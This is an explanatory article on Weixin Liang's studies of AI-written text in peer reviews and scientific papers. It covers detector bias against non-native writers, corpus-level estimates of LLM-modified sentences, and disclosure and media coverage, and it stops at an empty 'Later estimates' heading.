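# Weixin Liang on AI-written text in peer review and science: research integrity and policy

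## Why Liang measured whole collections of text instead of judging individuals

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Authors and editors rely on these reviewers to read the work and give their own opinion. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in response to instructions, made it much easier to submit a fluent review without doing either. ChatGPT, which runs on an LLM, came out on 30 November 2022. Over the following year, people speculated a good deal about how many reviews came from it, but nobody had measured the number.

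Weixin Liang began studying the question as a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, with James Zou as principal adviser and a changing group of coauthors. Liang's dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), combines five of the resulting studies. A 2023 study tested software for detecting AI-written text. A 2024 study estimated how much peer review text came from LLMs, and a 2025 study did the same for scientific papers. The remaining chapters extend the measurements to press releases, job postings and consumer complaints, and examine whether an LLM can give researchers useful comments on a manuscript.

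Most of this work was collaborative. In the dissertation, Liang describes leading both the detector study and the peer-review study, but the papers list equal first authors alongside Liang, with Mert Yuksekgonul, Yining Mao and Eric Wu on the detector study and Zachary Izzo and Yaohui Zhang on the peer-review study. Liang now does research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

### Detectors and non-native writers

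A detector is a program that judges whether AI wrote a particular text. Liang's reasons for not running each peer review through one go back to a 2023 study. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors widely used in March 2023, including GPTZero, Originality.AI and one from OpenAI, on two sets of essays written by people. One set held 91 essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The group collected these from a Chinese educational forum, and all dated from 2020 or earlier. The other set held 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

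On average, the detectors labelled 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.19% of the eighth-graders' essays. Humans wrote all of the essays, so every one of these labels was a false positive. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of them.

The group proposed an explanation based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each successive word, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a text full of predictable words scores low. LLMs tend to produce predictable words, so many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. But people with a limited English vocabulary also use predictable words. The 18 essays that all the detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

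To test the idea, the group had ChatGPT simplify the wording of the American essays, and the rate at which detectors flagged them rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. ChatGPT's rewriting alone cannot account for the rise, because a different ChatGPT edit of the TOEFL essays lowered their rate to 11.77%. The group also looked at 1,574 papers accepted by the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference that reviews full papers as journals do. Abstracts by authors based outside English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores. This evidence is weaker than that from the essays (the P-values are 0.035 and 0.033), but it concerns scientific writing. The study also found that people can fairly easily disguise AI text to get past such detectors.

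The study has drawn criticism, some of which its authors anticipated. They called it a pilot with small samples and noted that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two groups of essay writers also differ in much more than their first language, including their age and assigned task. *Style as a Confound* (2026) extends this objection to the whole line of research, arguing that higher detector scores for non-native writing may come from subject matter, disciplinary convention or personal habit rather than proficiency in English. The simplification experiment partly answers the objection, because it changed the wording but kept the author and topic the same. The detection company Turnitin replied that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification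 of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

The most substantial challenge comes from ETS, the organisation that runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) objects that the 2023 result rested on a small dataset but still led to calls for banning detectors. Hao points to two 2024 studies on a much larger dataset, which found that carefully developed detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native speakers. Yang Jiang, who led that work, puts the accuracy of the GRE detectors at close to 100%. Hao coauthored the two studies, but their result is plausible, because a developer can train a detector on thousands of real essays by non-native writers so that it learns to treat plain wording as normal.

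The bias therefore belongs to particular detectors and how their makers built them, and nobody should quote 61% as the error rate of detectors in general. ETS's success may not carry over to peer review. Hao says detection is tractable for the GRE because it has fixed questions, supervised conditions and a large stock of authentic answers. Outside such conditions, Hao regards accurate detection as unresolved, and says that no generally applicable method can reliably identify text that a person and an AI produced together. Peer reviews are difficult on both counts, because each one concerns a different paper and a reviewer may well have drafted half of it before using ChatGPT for the rest.

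### Estimating a share without classifying a text

In the dissertation, Liang gives a reason for studying whole populations of text: detection in individual texts is unreliable and may be biased. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that works on a corpus, a collection of texts studied as a whole, such as all the reviews submitted to one conference. The method estimates the share of sentences in the corpus that are LLM-modified, meaning that an LLM wrote them or changed them beyond correcting spelling and grammar. This estimated share is called α (alpha), and it does not identify which texts are affected.

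The procedure for the conference reviews had four steps.

1. The group collected human reference texts: 40,132 reviews from the 2018 to 2022 editions of ICLR, all of which predate ChatGPT.
2. They produced LLM reference texts by giving GPT-4 papers and the reviewing instructions that human reviewers receive, and having it write reviews.
3. For each adjective they counted the share of sentences containing it, p in the human texts and q in the LLM texts. The probability of a sentence under human authorship, P, is then the product of p for every adjective in the sentence and 1 − p for every adjective absent from it. Its probability under LLM authorship, Q, uses q in the same way.
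4. They treated the new corpus as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, and looked for the α that makes the observed sentences most likely. In symbols, this α maximises the sum, over all sentences, of log((1 − α)P + αQ).

The group chose adjectives because they gave more stable results than other kinds of word, and left out technical terms. In ICLR 2024 reviews, the chance that a sentence contained "meticulous" had risen 34.7-fold, and the chance that it contained "commendable" had risen 9.8-fold.

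An invented example with a single word shows how the estimate works. Suppose that a word occurs in 1% of human sentences and 10% of LLM sentences, and that it turns up in 1.9% of the sentences in a new corpus. If the corpus were entirely human the figure would be 1%, and if it came entirely from an LLM it would be 10%. The observed 1.9% lies one tenth of the way between them:

α = (1.9 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 10%

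Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test with known error rates.

In a sample of 10,000 sentences from this corpus, the LLM wrote 1,000, of which 100 contain the word, and humans wrote 9,000, of which 90 contain it. A sentence with the word therefore has a 100 in 190 chance, about 53%, of being LLM text. An editor who treated the word as proof would wrongly accuse the writers of 90 sentences and miss 900 of the 1,000 LLM sentences. The estimate for the whole corpus avoids this problem because the calculation already allows for human sentences that contain the word.

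A real review has many sentences, and several telltale words in one review would raise the probability well above 53%. But the formula for P and Q treats each word as independent of the others, when someone who likes "meticulous" may well like "intricate" too. For a single reviewer with a florid style, this would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The group could check how much error this causes in estimates for a corpus by testing the method on mixtures of known composition. There is no comparable check for a judgment about one person, so the method can't establish that a particular reviewer used AI.

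Measuring whole collections was also more accurate than classifying individual sentences. The group trained a conventional classifier on the same reference texts, had it label sentences one by one, and counted the labels. Its error reached 6.2 percentage points on ICLR reviews and 11.2 points on reviews from other conferences, compared with 1.8 and 2.4 points for the mixture method. Three published detectors did even worse, with estimates that hardly changed when the true share of LLM text changed.

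### The estimates for peer reviews

To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human reviews from just before ChatGPT's release with LLM-written reviews, which made up 0% to 25% of each mixture. The estimate was never more than 2.4 percentage points from the true share. They then applied the method to reviews from after the release at four conferences: ICLR and NeurIPS (machine learning), CoRL (robotics) and EMNLP (language technology). They used adjectives for the main estimates and repeated the calculation with adverbs and verbs.

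| Reviews | Last edition before ChatGPT | First edition after, main estimate | Same edition, adverbs | Same edition, verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% | 9.1% | 13.5% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% | 11.7% | 20.6% |

The figures from before ChatGPT are the method's error when the true share is zero or very close to it, not evidence of early LLM use. The increase at ICLR is therefore about nine points, not the full 10.6%. That increase is hard to dispute because it appears at every conference with earlier data, whichever kind of word the group used, and the main estimates are nearly flat in the years before ChatGPT.

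The exact level for EMNLP is less certain than its published confidence interval of half a point either way, which covers only sampling error. Using adverbs instead of adjectives moves the estimate by five points. EMNLP also lacks an earlier year for comparison. Its reviews unsurprisingly had the highest estimate, since specialists in language technology may, as the group notes, have known these tools earlier and better than others. Estimates differed just as much between research topics within one conference. At ICLR 2024, the estimate was 20.9% for reviews of papers on datasets and benchmarks and 5.0% for papers on causal reasoning.

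Reviews for 15 Nature Portfolio journals, for which the group trained a separate model, showed no significant rise. The estimate went from 1.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, a change smaller than the model's error of about one point in testing. The group reads this as a sign that the wider sciences responded to AI tools differently from machine learning. This may be right, but the two sets of reviews are not fully comparable. The journal reviews cover only accepted papers, whereas ICLR also publishes reviews of rejected ones. Journals are also slow, so some reviews of papers accepted early in 2023 were probably written before ChatGPT existed.

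### Limits of the method

In the tests, the method tended to overestimate low shares and underestimate high ones. With ICLR reviews, for example, it estimated a true share of 0% as 1.6% and a true share of 25% as 23.3%. This makes differences between venues look somewhat smaller but doesn't reverse them.

The estimate also depends on the LLM reference texts resembling what reviewers submit. When the group used a differently worded instruction to produce the test reviews, the largest error grew from 2.4 to 3.9 points. Reference texts from the older GPT-3.5 gave much the same results as those from GPT-4, which is reassuring for 2023, when ChatGPT dominated the market, but less so for later years. Hao found that detectors trained on essays from GPT-4 and closely related models generally struggled with essays from GPT-5. Those detectors judge single essays, but the mixture method also depends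 on its examples, so anyone who repeats the measurement today needs new reference texts from the models reviewers now use.

Changes in who writes are another source of error. The 2023 study suggests a possible objection to Liang's own method, because if plain wording leads a detector to flag non-native writers' text as AI-written, it might also inflate α. The human reference texts guard against this by including many reviews by non-native speakers, so that their usual wording counts as human. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, the 2025 study by Liang, Zhang and colleagues, reports consistently low false positives for papers from 2022, many of them by multilingual scholars. The safeguard would weaken if the mix of writers changed a great deal after the reference years, or if style changed more generally, for instance because people picked up words like "meticulous"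 from reading LLM text. The method detects a statistical pattern that resembles LLM writing, and the group says this is not a direct measure of use.

α does not distinguish between a few texts that an LLM wrote entirely and many that it partly reworked. Liang reports a test on abstracts of scientific papers in five fields. Proofreading by an LLM raised the estimate by about one percentage point above the baseline. The estimate rose to about 50% when an LLM restructured the abstracts, and to as much as 97% when it generated them in full. Liang concludes that the estimates are a lower bound if lighter kinds of assistance are included. The group also tested a realistic case in peer review, in which an LLM expands a reviewer's bullet points into a full review. The method counted these reviews almost entirely as LLM-written, although the judgements came from a person.

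A nine-point increase at ICLR could mean that about one reviewer in eleven submitted reviews that an LLM had written or expanded from notes. If restructuring affects reviews as it affects abstracts, the increase could also mean that nearly one in five had an LLM rework a finished draft. Liang and colleagues write that they do not believe many reviewers have ChatGPT write entire reviews, but they cannot determine this from their data.

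## Uniform feedback and less engaged reviewers

α cannot identify who used an LLM, but it can be estimated for any large group of reviews. Liang and colleagues therefore grouped the reviews from their four conferences in several ways, such as by how closely they resembled other reviews or how late they were submitted, and estimated α for each group. The differences bear on the worries that LLM use gives authors much the same comments from every reviewer and that reviewers put less of their own work into their reviews.

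### Similarity between reviews

The group used an OpenAI model to turn each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. For each paper, they averaged the embeddings of its reviews and labelled the review nearest to this average "convergent" and the one farthest from it "divergent". They then grouped the convergent and divergent reviews across all papers and estimated α for each group.

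Convergent reviews had a higher α than divergent ones at all four conferences: 13.1% against 7.2% at ICLR 2024, 11.6% against 6.1% at NeurIPS 2023, 19.6% against 12.8% at EMNLP 2023, and 7.6% against 5.1% at CoRL 2023. CoRL had only 759 reviews, and its two confidence intervals overlap. The other gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Conferences ask several people to review the same paper partly because they notice different things. The group worried about losing this variety and call the loss homogenization. Authors who receive generated text instead of an expert's review lose a chance to hear from several independent specialists, and get formulaic comments rather than the unusual idea a colleague might have had. The group also cite research on bias in LLM output and think it likely that the text converges on the language and habits of thought of certain groups of people, though they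 did not test this on the reviews.

The comparison cannot show that variety has fallen. Every set of reviews has one nearest its average and one farthest away, however varied the set is, and the group published these figures only for conferences after ChatGPT's release. The comparison also cannot show that LLMs caused the convergence, because reviewers who stick to safe, standard comments may also be more willing to use ChatGPT. The paper is inconsistent on this point, calling the result a "Homogenization Correlation" in its summary of findings and a "Homogenization Effect" in the section on the test.

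Embeddings also mix style with substance. Two reviews with unrelated objections could have similar embeddings if both were put through ChatGPT, while two reviews that make the same objection in very different words could have embeddings that are far apart.

Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, avoided this problem by counting shared criticisms. An LLM listed the problems each reviewer raised, then matched the ones that recurred across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews came out in November 2026. Each reviewer raised about as many problems as before, but a third reviewer added an average of 5.46 that the other two had missed, down from 6.12.

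Gusev also ran a detector on the reviews. Pairs of reviews flagged as LLM-written or LLM-edited overlapped more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 points in 2026–2027. Shared phrasing explains little of this, since the overlap rose by only 0.9 points when an LLM rewrote pairs of older human reviews from outlines of their points. The detector also seems unlikely to be merely picking out people who make common criticisms, since before ChatGPT the reviews with the highest detector scores overlapped no more than the rest.

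Liang's group therefore seems to have been right to suspect that LLM-assisted reviews have less distinctive content, but embeddings were a poor way to test this. Using a different embedding model, Gusev found that reviews of the same ICLR paper were already growing more similar before ChatGPT. Their similarity then barely changed between 2026 and 2027, when the overlap in criticisms jumped. The conference as a whole lost variety only after ICLR 2024, whose reviews Liang's group had studied. The average overlap in criticisms that year was 8.9%, lower than the 10.5% of 2020. Pairs of flagged reviews overlapped more, at 12.4%, but they made up only 0.4% of all pairs.

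The cause of the recent jump is less clear. Overlap also rose between reviews that the detector did not flag. Gusev attributes only 5.6 of the 9.3 points to pairs with flagged reviews, and this breakdown does not show what caused the rise. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take the substance of their reviews from an LLM and write it up in their own words, which no text detector could catch. ICLR also changed its 2027 form to ask for "critical" strengths and weaknesses, which may have steered reviewers towards the same main problems, but Gusev did not isolate the effect of that wording. A rise also appeared when three other LLMs repeated the whole procedure on a sample, but no human checked how the models matched criticisms across reviews.

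### Similarity between papers

In the 2025 study of scientific papers, Liang and colleagues ran a parallel test on computer science abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. They split the abstracts at the median distance between each abstract's embedding and its nearest neighbour. By September 2024, α was 23.0% for the half with closer neighbours and 18.7% for the other half. The same pattern held within each of computer vision, machine learning and language research.

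LLMs may be making abstracts more alike, perhaps because authors adopt a style they think sounds prestigious. But similar research could instead be leading to LLM use. Teams chasing the same result will write similar abstracts anyway, and competition may push them to use an LLM to publish faster.

To explore this, the group took the 1,000 abstracts from 2023 that looked most LLM-written and the 1,000 that looked most human. Liang's dissertation gives the average distance from each group to its nearest neighbours, with smaller numbers meaning greater similarity:

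| Abstracts from 2023 | Distance to nearest 2022 paper | Distance to nearest 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely LLM-written | 0.798 | 0.748 |
| Most likely human-written | 0.792 | 0.781 |

The two groups were almost equally far from papers from 2022, so they seem to have come from equally crowded fields. Among papers from 2023, however, the LLM-like abstracts had closer neighbours. Liang and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that LLM use contributes to the similarity.

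This reading relies on papers from 2022 to show how crowded a field was in 2023. A paper on a topic that took off after ChatGPT would have few close neighbours among the 2022 papers but many among those from 2023. LLM research is such a topic, and people who study LLMs are probably more likely than most to write with them. Shared LLM phrasing would also make abstracts more similar even if their ideas were unrelated, and Liang's dissertation leaves open whether the papers cluster in "style or content". The published study describes its links between LLM use and paper characteristics as correlations that other factors, such as topic, could affect.

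A longer series suggests that LLMs did not start the trend. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared more than 26,000 papers in eight fields with work from the preceding five years. They kept the comparison sample at a fixed size so that growth in the literature could not by itself produce more matches. The average share of a paper's text that closely resembled earlier work rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. The number of matched passages expressing essentially the same scientific idea rose to more than five times its earlier annual average. But the increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Doron-Arad and Mossel call LLMs a plausible contributor that may be speeding up an existing convergence, but say they have not established the main cause.

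### GPT-4's comments on papers

Liang's earlier work is evidence against one simple explanation for uniform feedback, that LLMs make the same remarks about every paper. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions, and matched its criticisms with those of the human reviewers. For the Nature-family papers, 57.55% of GPT-4's comments matched a comment from at least one human reviewer. If GPT-4's comments had been generic, swapping the feedback between papers from the same journal and category would have changed this figure little, but it fell to 1.13%.

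Points in GPT-4's feedback matched an individual reviewer's about as often as two reviewers' points matched each other (30.85% versus 28.58%), but the emphasis was different. On ICLR papers, GPT-4's feedback mentioned the implications of the research 7.27 times more often than human feedback did, and novelty 10.69 times less often. It was also 2.19 times more likely to include requests for experiments on more datasets, while human feedback was 6.71 times more likely to include requests for ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see what that part contributes. So GPT-4's comments can be specific to a paper and still fall into a few standard kinds.

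GPT-4 was also better at finding the points on which reviewers agreed. For Nature-family papers, it matched 11.39% of the comments made by only one reviewer and 31.67% of those made by three or more. This suggests that an LLM-written review would be close to the average of a paper's reviews, and Liang's group later found more LLM text in reviews that were close to that average. This tendency can be useful, since a problem that several experts notice is often important, but it makes an LLM a poor substitute for a reviewer who sees what the others missed.

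Later research on real reviews has found some of the same slant. According to Gusev, *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026), which covers ICLR and NeurIPS, found that LLM-assisted ICLR reviews mention originality less. Gusev also cites Gartenberg and colleagues, who found a narrower range of topics in LLM-generated reviews at a management journal. In Gusev's own data, requests about the scope of experiments grew from 13% of ICLR criticisms in 2020–2022 to 18% in 2027, and complaints about clarity fell from 24% to 10%. Some of that fall may reflect clearer papers rather than changes in reviewing, because authors can use LLMs to polish their text.

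In the 2023 study, Liang's group also asked researchers what they thought of GPT-4's comments on their own papers. Of 308 respondents at 110 US institutions, 57.4% found the feedback helpful or very helpful. 82.4% found it more beneficial than feedback from at least some human reviewers, but that figure includes the 41.9% of all respondents who rated it less helpful than many human reviews and more helpful than some. Only 20.4% rated it above human feedback. The respondents had volunteered, and all worked in AI or computational biology, so they were probably more open to such a tool than most scientists. Even so, some complained that the comments were vague or lacked deep criticism of a method's design.

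Liang and colleagues argued that researchers should use LLM feedback mainly to improve a manuscript before submitting it, and that expert reviewers should engage deeply with the paper and assess it without relying on such feedback. This distinction between helping authors and replacing reviewers is sensible, because an author can ignore a bad suggestion from GPT-4 but has to answer a bad review. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a middle ground, a randomised experiment at ICLR in which reviewers judged the paper first and an LLM then offered them optional feedback on 20,000 reviews. Of those reviewers, 27% updated their reviews, which became 80 words longer.

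### Deadlines, citations, confidence and replies

In the peer-review study, Liang and colleagues also looked for signs of reviewer effort. They compared reviews filed within three days of the deadline with earlier ones, and used "et al." as a rough sign that a reviewer had cited other research. They counted confidence as low if the reviewer chose 1 or 2 on a five-point scale. The table gives α for each group.

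| Conference | Within 3 days of deadline | Earlier | No citation | Citation | Low confidence | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 11.3% | 8.8% | 12.8% | 6.5% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 9.5% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 5.0% | 10.3% | 8.9% |
| CoRL 2023 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 2.2% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 17.1% | 14.2% | 17.7% | 10.6% | 17.6% | 16.6% |

The deadline gap is consistent but small. Even the earlier ICLR reviews had an α of 8.8%, far above the 1.6% estimated for the year before ChatGPT, so a last-minute rush can explain only a little of the LLM text. The citation gap is larger, partly because LLMs of the time tended to leave out scholarly citations, so a review written by one would usually fall into the group without them. Liang and colleagues add that people drawn to ChatGPT might have cited less research anyway.

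The result for reviewer confidence is the weakest, with overlapping intervals at CoRL and EMNLP. Liang and colleagues suggest that using an LLM may detach reviewers from their reviews and make them less confident in what they submit. It is at least as likely that reviewers who feel they lack expertise turn to an LLM for help. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* complicates both explanations because it found changes in tone among both highly confident and unsure reviewers, and raises LLM use as a possible reason for both.

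The clearest pattern is that α was higher for reviewers who replied less to rebuttals, the authors' responses to their reviews. At ICLR, α was 13.3% for reviewers who posted no replies during the discussion and 3.6% for those who posted four or more. At NeurIPS, the corresponding figures were 12.8% and 1.9%. This matters because authors depend on the discussion to correct a reviewer's misreading.

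Liang and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between LLM use and fewer replies. Reviewers may use an LLM as a quick fix to avoid further engagement, which would undermine their role in improving the research. Or they may be overloaded, since AI conferences are very short of reviewers and people who agree to review more papers may need an LLM to keep up. Some reviewers may also have had nothing to answer, because authors sometimes withdraw a paper after reading its reviews. The data cannot show which explanation is right, and Liang and colleagues make no causal claim. They ask organisers to consider the link so that every paper gets adequate feedback.

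They also decline to call the use of AI in reviewing good or bad, but their wording is not always neutral. They describe collections without generated text as "unpolluted".

Later studies also examined reviewers' scores. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* summarises an analysis of ICLR reviews in which AI-assisted reviewers scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviewers of the same papers, with a 3.1% increase in the probability of acceptance. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), which uses Liang's technique to track LLM use at ICLR, reports that LLM-assisted reviewers more often gave middling scores. They scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. This difference need not reflect favouritism, because LLM-assisted papers tended to get lower scores in the first place, and a reviewer who gives everything a middling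 score will raise the weakest papers' scores most. In a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, which Gusev summarises, allowing limited LLM use left scores and decisions almost unchanged. The higher scores elsewhere may therefore depend more on which reviewers choose to use LLMs, or how heavily they use them, than on access to the tools.

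## AI-written papers, disclosure and the reception in Nature and Science

In the 2025 study, published in Nature Human Behaviour, Liang and colleagues turned from peer reviews to papers. They collected 1,121,912 papers dated January 2020 to September 2024. About 861,000 were arXiv preprints, which authors post publicly without waiting for peer review, and 205,000 came from bioRxiv, a similar server for biology. The other 56,000 had appeared in 15 Nature Portfolio journals.

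The group changed how they produced the LLM reference text, because an LLM given only a paper's title will invent results. They had the LLM summarise a real paragraph from before ChatGPT as an outline and then write a new paragraph from the outline, so the human and LLM reference texts had nearly the same content. The group also switched from adjectives alone to the full vocabulary. In tests on known mixtures of human and LLM text, the estimates stayed within 3.5 percentage points of the true LLM share.

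| Papers | November 2022 | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (arXiv) | 2.4% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science (arXiv) | 2.9% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Mathematics (arXiv) | 2.5% | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| Nature Portfolio journals | 3.4% | 8.9% | 9.4% |

All of these figures are shares of sentences. As with the reviews, the figures from just before ChatGPT (November 2022) show the method's error. The rise in computer science is many times larger than this error, but the 4.1% for mathematics introductions is hardly distinguishable from it. The Nature Portfolio figures probably lag behind the preprints, because a journal article may come out many months after its authors wrote it.

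The increase began about five months after ChatGPT's release. In computer science papers, α was higher in abstracts, introductions, related-work sections and conclusions than in methods and experiments sections. The group thinks authors may feel more comfortable using an LLM to summarise.

### Publication pressure

Computer scientists who posted more preprints had more LLM-modified text. In September 2024, α in abstracts was 22.9% for first authors with three or more first-authored preprints in the previous year and 20.0% for those with two or fewer. It was also higher for papers of up to 5,000 words (22.0%) than for longer ones (19.3%), although this difference did not appear in language research. α was higher in crowded research areas too, and Liang and colleagues suggested from these results that competition and pressure to publish quickly may encourage LLM use.

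The gaps are only about three points, and even the less frequent posters had an α of 20%, so whatever drove most of the LLM use affected both groups. The causation could also run the other way, with LLMs helping people write more papers.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this second possibility in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in Science that December. They used Liang's detection method but estimated α for each abstract separately, and counted a preprint as LLM-assisted if the result exceeded 10%. They classed an author as an "adopter" from the first such preprint. Compared with similar authors who never crossed the threshold, adopters went on to post 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN, a server for the social sciences.

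An abstract has few sentences, so the label on any one paper is unreliable. Some wrong labels matter less in a comparison of many thousands of authors, and adopters were still more productive when the group moved the threshold. Timing is a bigger problem. Someone who posts three papers in a month has three chances to cross the threshold, so the month of apparent adoption would tend to be productive even if LLMs had no effect. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the adoption date may depend on productivity, and that people who choose to use LLMs may differ from those who do not.

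### Disclosure and dependence on private companies

Liang's group also read 200 randomly chosen computer science papers posted to arXiv in February 2024. Only two disclosed that the authors had used an LLM in writing. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%, but that is still low for the field with the most LLM text. The group suggests that disclosure policies may have been unclear or that authors may have had reasons not to disclose. They did not ask the authors or check whether any of the papers without a disclosure broke a rule.

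Larger counts have since found disclosure to be similarly rare. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, searched the full text of astronomy papers for statements of LLM use and found one in 0.81% of papers from 2025. They estimate that 54% of that year's papers show traces of LLM use, so there was about one declaration for every 66 such papers. Nearly all the declarations mention only grammar, clarity or language editing. Authors who used an LLM more heavily may be less willing to say so, or most of those who declared nothing may also have only polished their English and thought that didn't need declaring.

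Doctoral students also rarely disclose AI use. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI*, examined nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They found AI writing in 29% of those filed in 2026, while fewer than 5% disclosed any AI use. They identified few universities whose AI policies explicitly address dissertation research, which fits the suggestion by Liang's group that unclear rules partly explain the lack of disclosure.

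In their 2025 paper, Liang and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on LLMs owned by private companies could put the security and autonomy of scientific work at risk. They note that ChatGPT accounted for more than three-quarters of web traffic to such tools, and leave to others the question of how the dominance of a few for-profit organisations might affect the independence of science. In their earlier peer-review study, they had mentioned that reviewers who paste an unpublished manuscript into a company's LLM may expose it. Neither study measured any such harm.

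### A lower barrier and a new suspicion

In biology preprints, α was higher for authors based in China and continental Europe than for those in North America and the UK. In computer science it was similar across these regions by the end of the study. The group excluded papers from Africa and South America because there were too few. It also points out that an author's institution is a poor guide to their first language.

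They think the pattern in biology likely arises because English dominates scientific publishing, which puts researchers who grew up speaking another language at a disadvantage. An LLM that produces standard academic English could reduce that disadvantage. Later studies support this. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that authors used LLMs in 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from elsewhere. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that output rose more after LLM adoption among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions (43.0% to 89.3%, depending on the preprint server) than among those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries (23.7% to 46.2%). Names are a rough proxy for language, and more preprints need not mean more accepted papers.

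But the words that LLMs favour can also mark out a writer. Liang's group cites a study that Haley Lepp, one of Liang's coauthors, wrote with Smith and without Liang. It found that ChatGPT may hide errors in English, but that peer reviewers now treat words like "delve" as a sign that the author may not be a native speaker. Writers expect this and try to remove such words. A researcher can therefore be marked down for awkward English and then attract suspicion for using the tool that fixed it, and an AI detector may also wrongly flag their work. Liang's group also cites evidence that LLMs push content as well as wording towards Western norms, and questions whether linguistic assimilation is desirable.

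Kusumegi and colleagues found a related problem. Among preprints without signs of an LLM, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to reach a journal or conference, but among LLM-assisted preprints, they were less likely to. Editors can no longer infer much from polished prose about the care behind a paper, and the group fears that they will rely on an author's reputation and institution instead. This would hurt many of the researchers LLMs were supposed to help.

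*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that LLM assistance is not simply a marker of lower-quality research. It also argues that researchers who treat LLM assistance mainly as a detection problem may overlook how LLMs change citation, authorship and recognition, particularly for people who work across languages.

### Coverage in Nature and Science

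Nature reported on the peer-review study in April 2024. According to the extract on the website Digital Scholarship, the analysis suggested that chatbots had substantially modified "up to 17%" of peer-review reports. Nature also noted that it was unclear whether reviewers had used chatbots to write whole reviews or to improve their own drafts.

The 17% figure comes from the estimate for EMNLP 2023 (16.9%), the highest of the four conferences. EMNLP supplied about 6,400 of the nearly 50,000 reviews from after ChatGPT's release, and the average across all four conferences, weighted by number of reviews, is about 11%. More importantly, 16.9% is a share of sentences, so the share of reviews containing some LLM text could be well above 17%, and the share written entirely by an LLM could be close to zero.

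James Zou of Stanford's Department of Biomedical Data Science, the study's senior author, returned to the subject in a Nature column in November 2024 (*Zou*, 2024). He introduced it with the line "Up to 17% of the peer reviews are written by artificial intelligence". This line makes an error that the April report did not, because it presents a figure for AI-modified sentences as a figure for AI-written reviews, which Liang's group did not believe were common.

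The column's recommendations do not depend on the 17%. According to The Publication Plan's summary, *ChatGPT and peer review*, Zou regards the adoption of AI in publishing as inevitable and wants guidelines instead of a ban. He recommends that reviewers disclose their use of AI and check its output, and that AI support reviewers without making decisions. He also favours more interaction between people, citing OpenReview, where authors and reviewers discuss papers. His call for more interaction fits the earlier finding that α was highest among reviewers who never replied to authors. These recommendations are Zou's own and do not come from his paper with Liang.

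In August 2025, Science covered the 2025 study in a news report, *One-fifth of computer science papers may include AI content* (Jacobs, 2025), which gave the result as a share of papers. The text, which a City University of New York blog reposted as *New Study* (2025), refers to "up to 22% of computer science papers" and later to 22.5% of computer science abstracts. Both figures should be given as shares of sentences. If an LLM had modified half the sentences in each affected abstract, 22.5% of sentences would mean 45% of abstracts, so the headline probably understates how many papers contain LLM text.

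The journalist blurred the difference between a share of papers and a share of sentences, but the study is also unclear about it. Its abstract puts "up to 22%" directly after "computer science papers", and its methods section first defines α as a fraction of documents, with the use of sentences for the main results clarified later.

Jacobs quoted Zou, but not Liang, as calling LLMs "for good or for bad, an integral part of the scientific process itself". Alex Glynn, who keeps a database of suspected AI use in papers, thought the differences between fields might mean the conversation should focus on particular disciplines. Dmitry Kobak, a data scientist at the University of Tübingen, praised the statistics but suspected the true level was higher, since authors may delete words now known as signs of AI.

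### Later estimates

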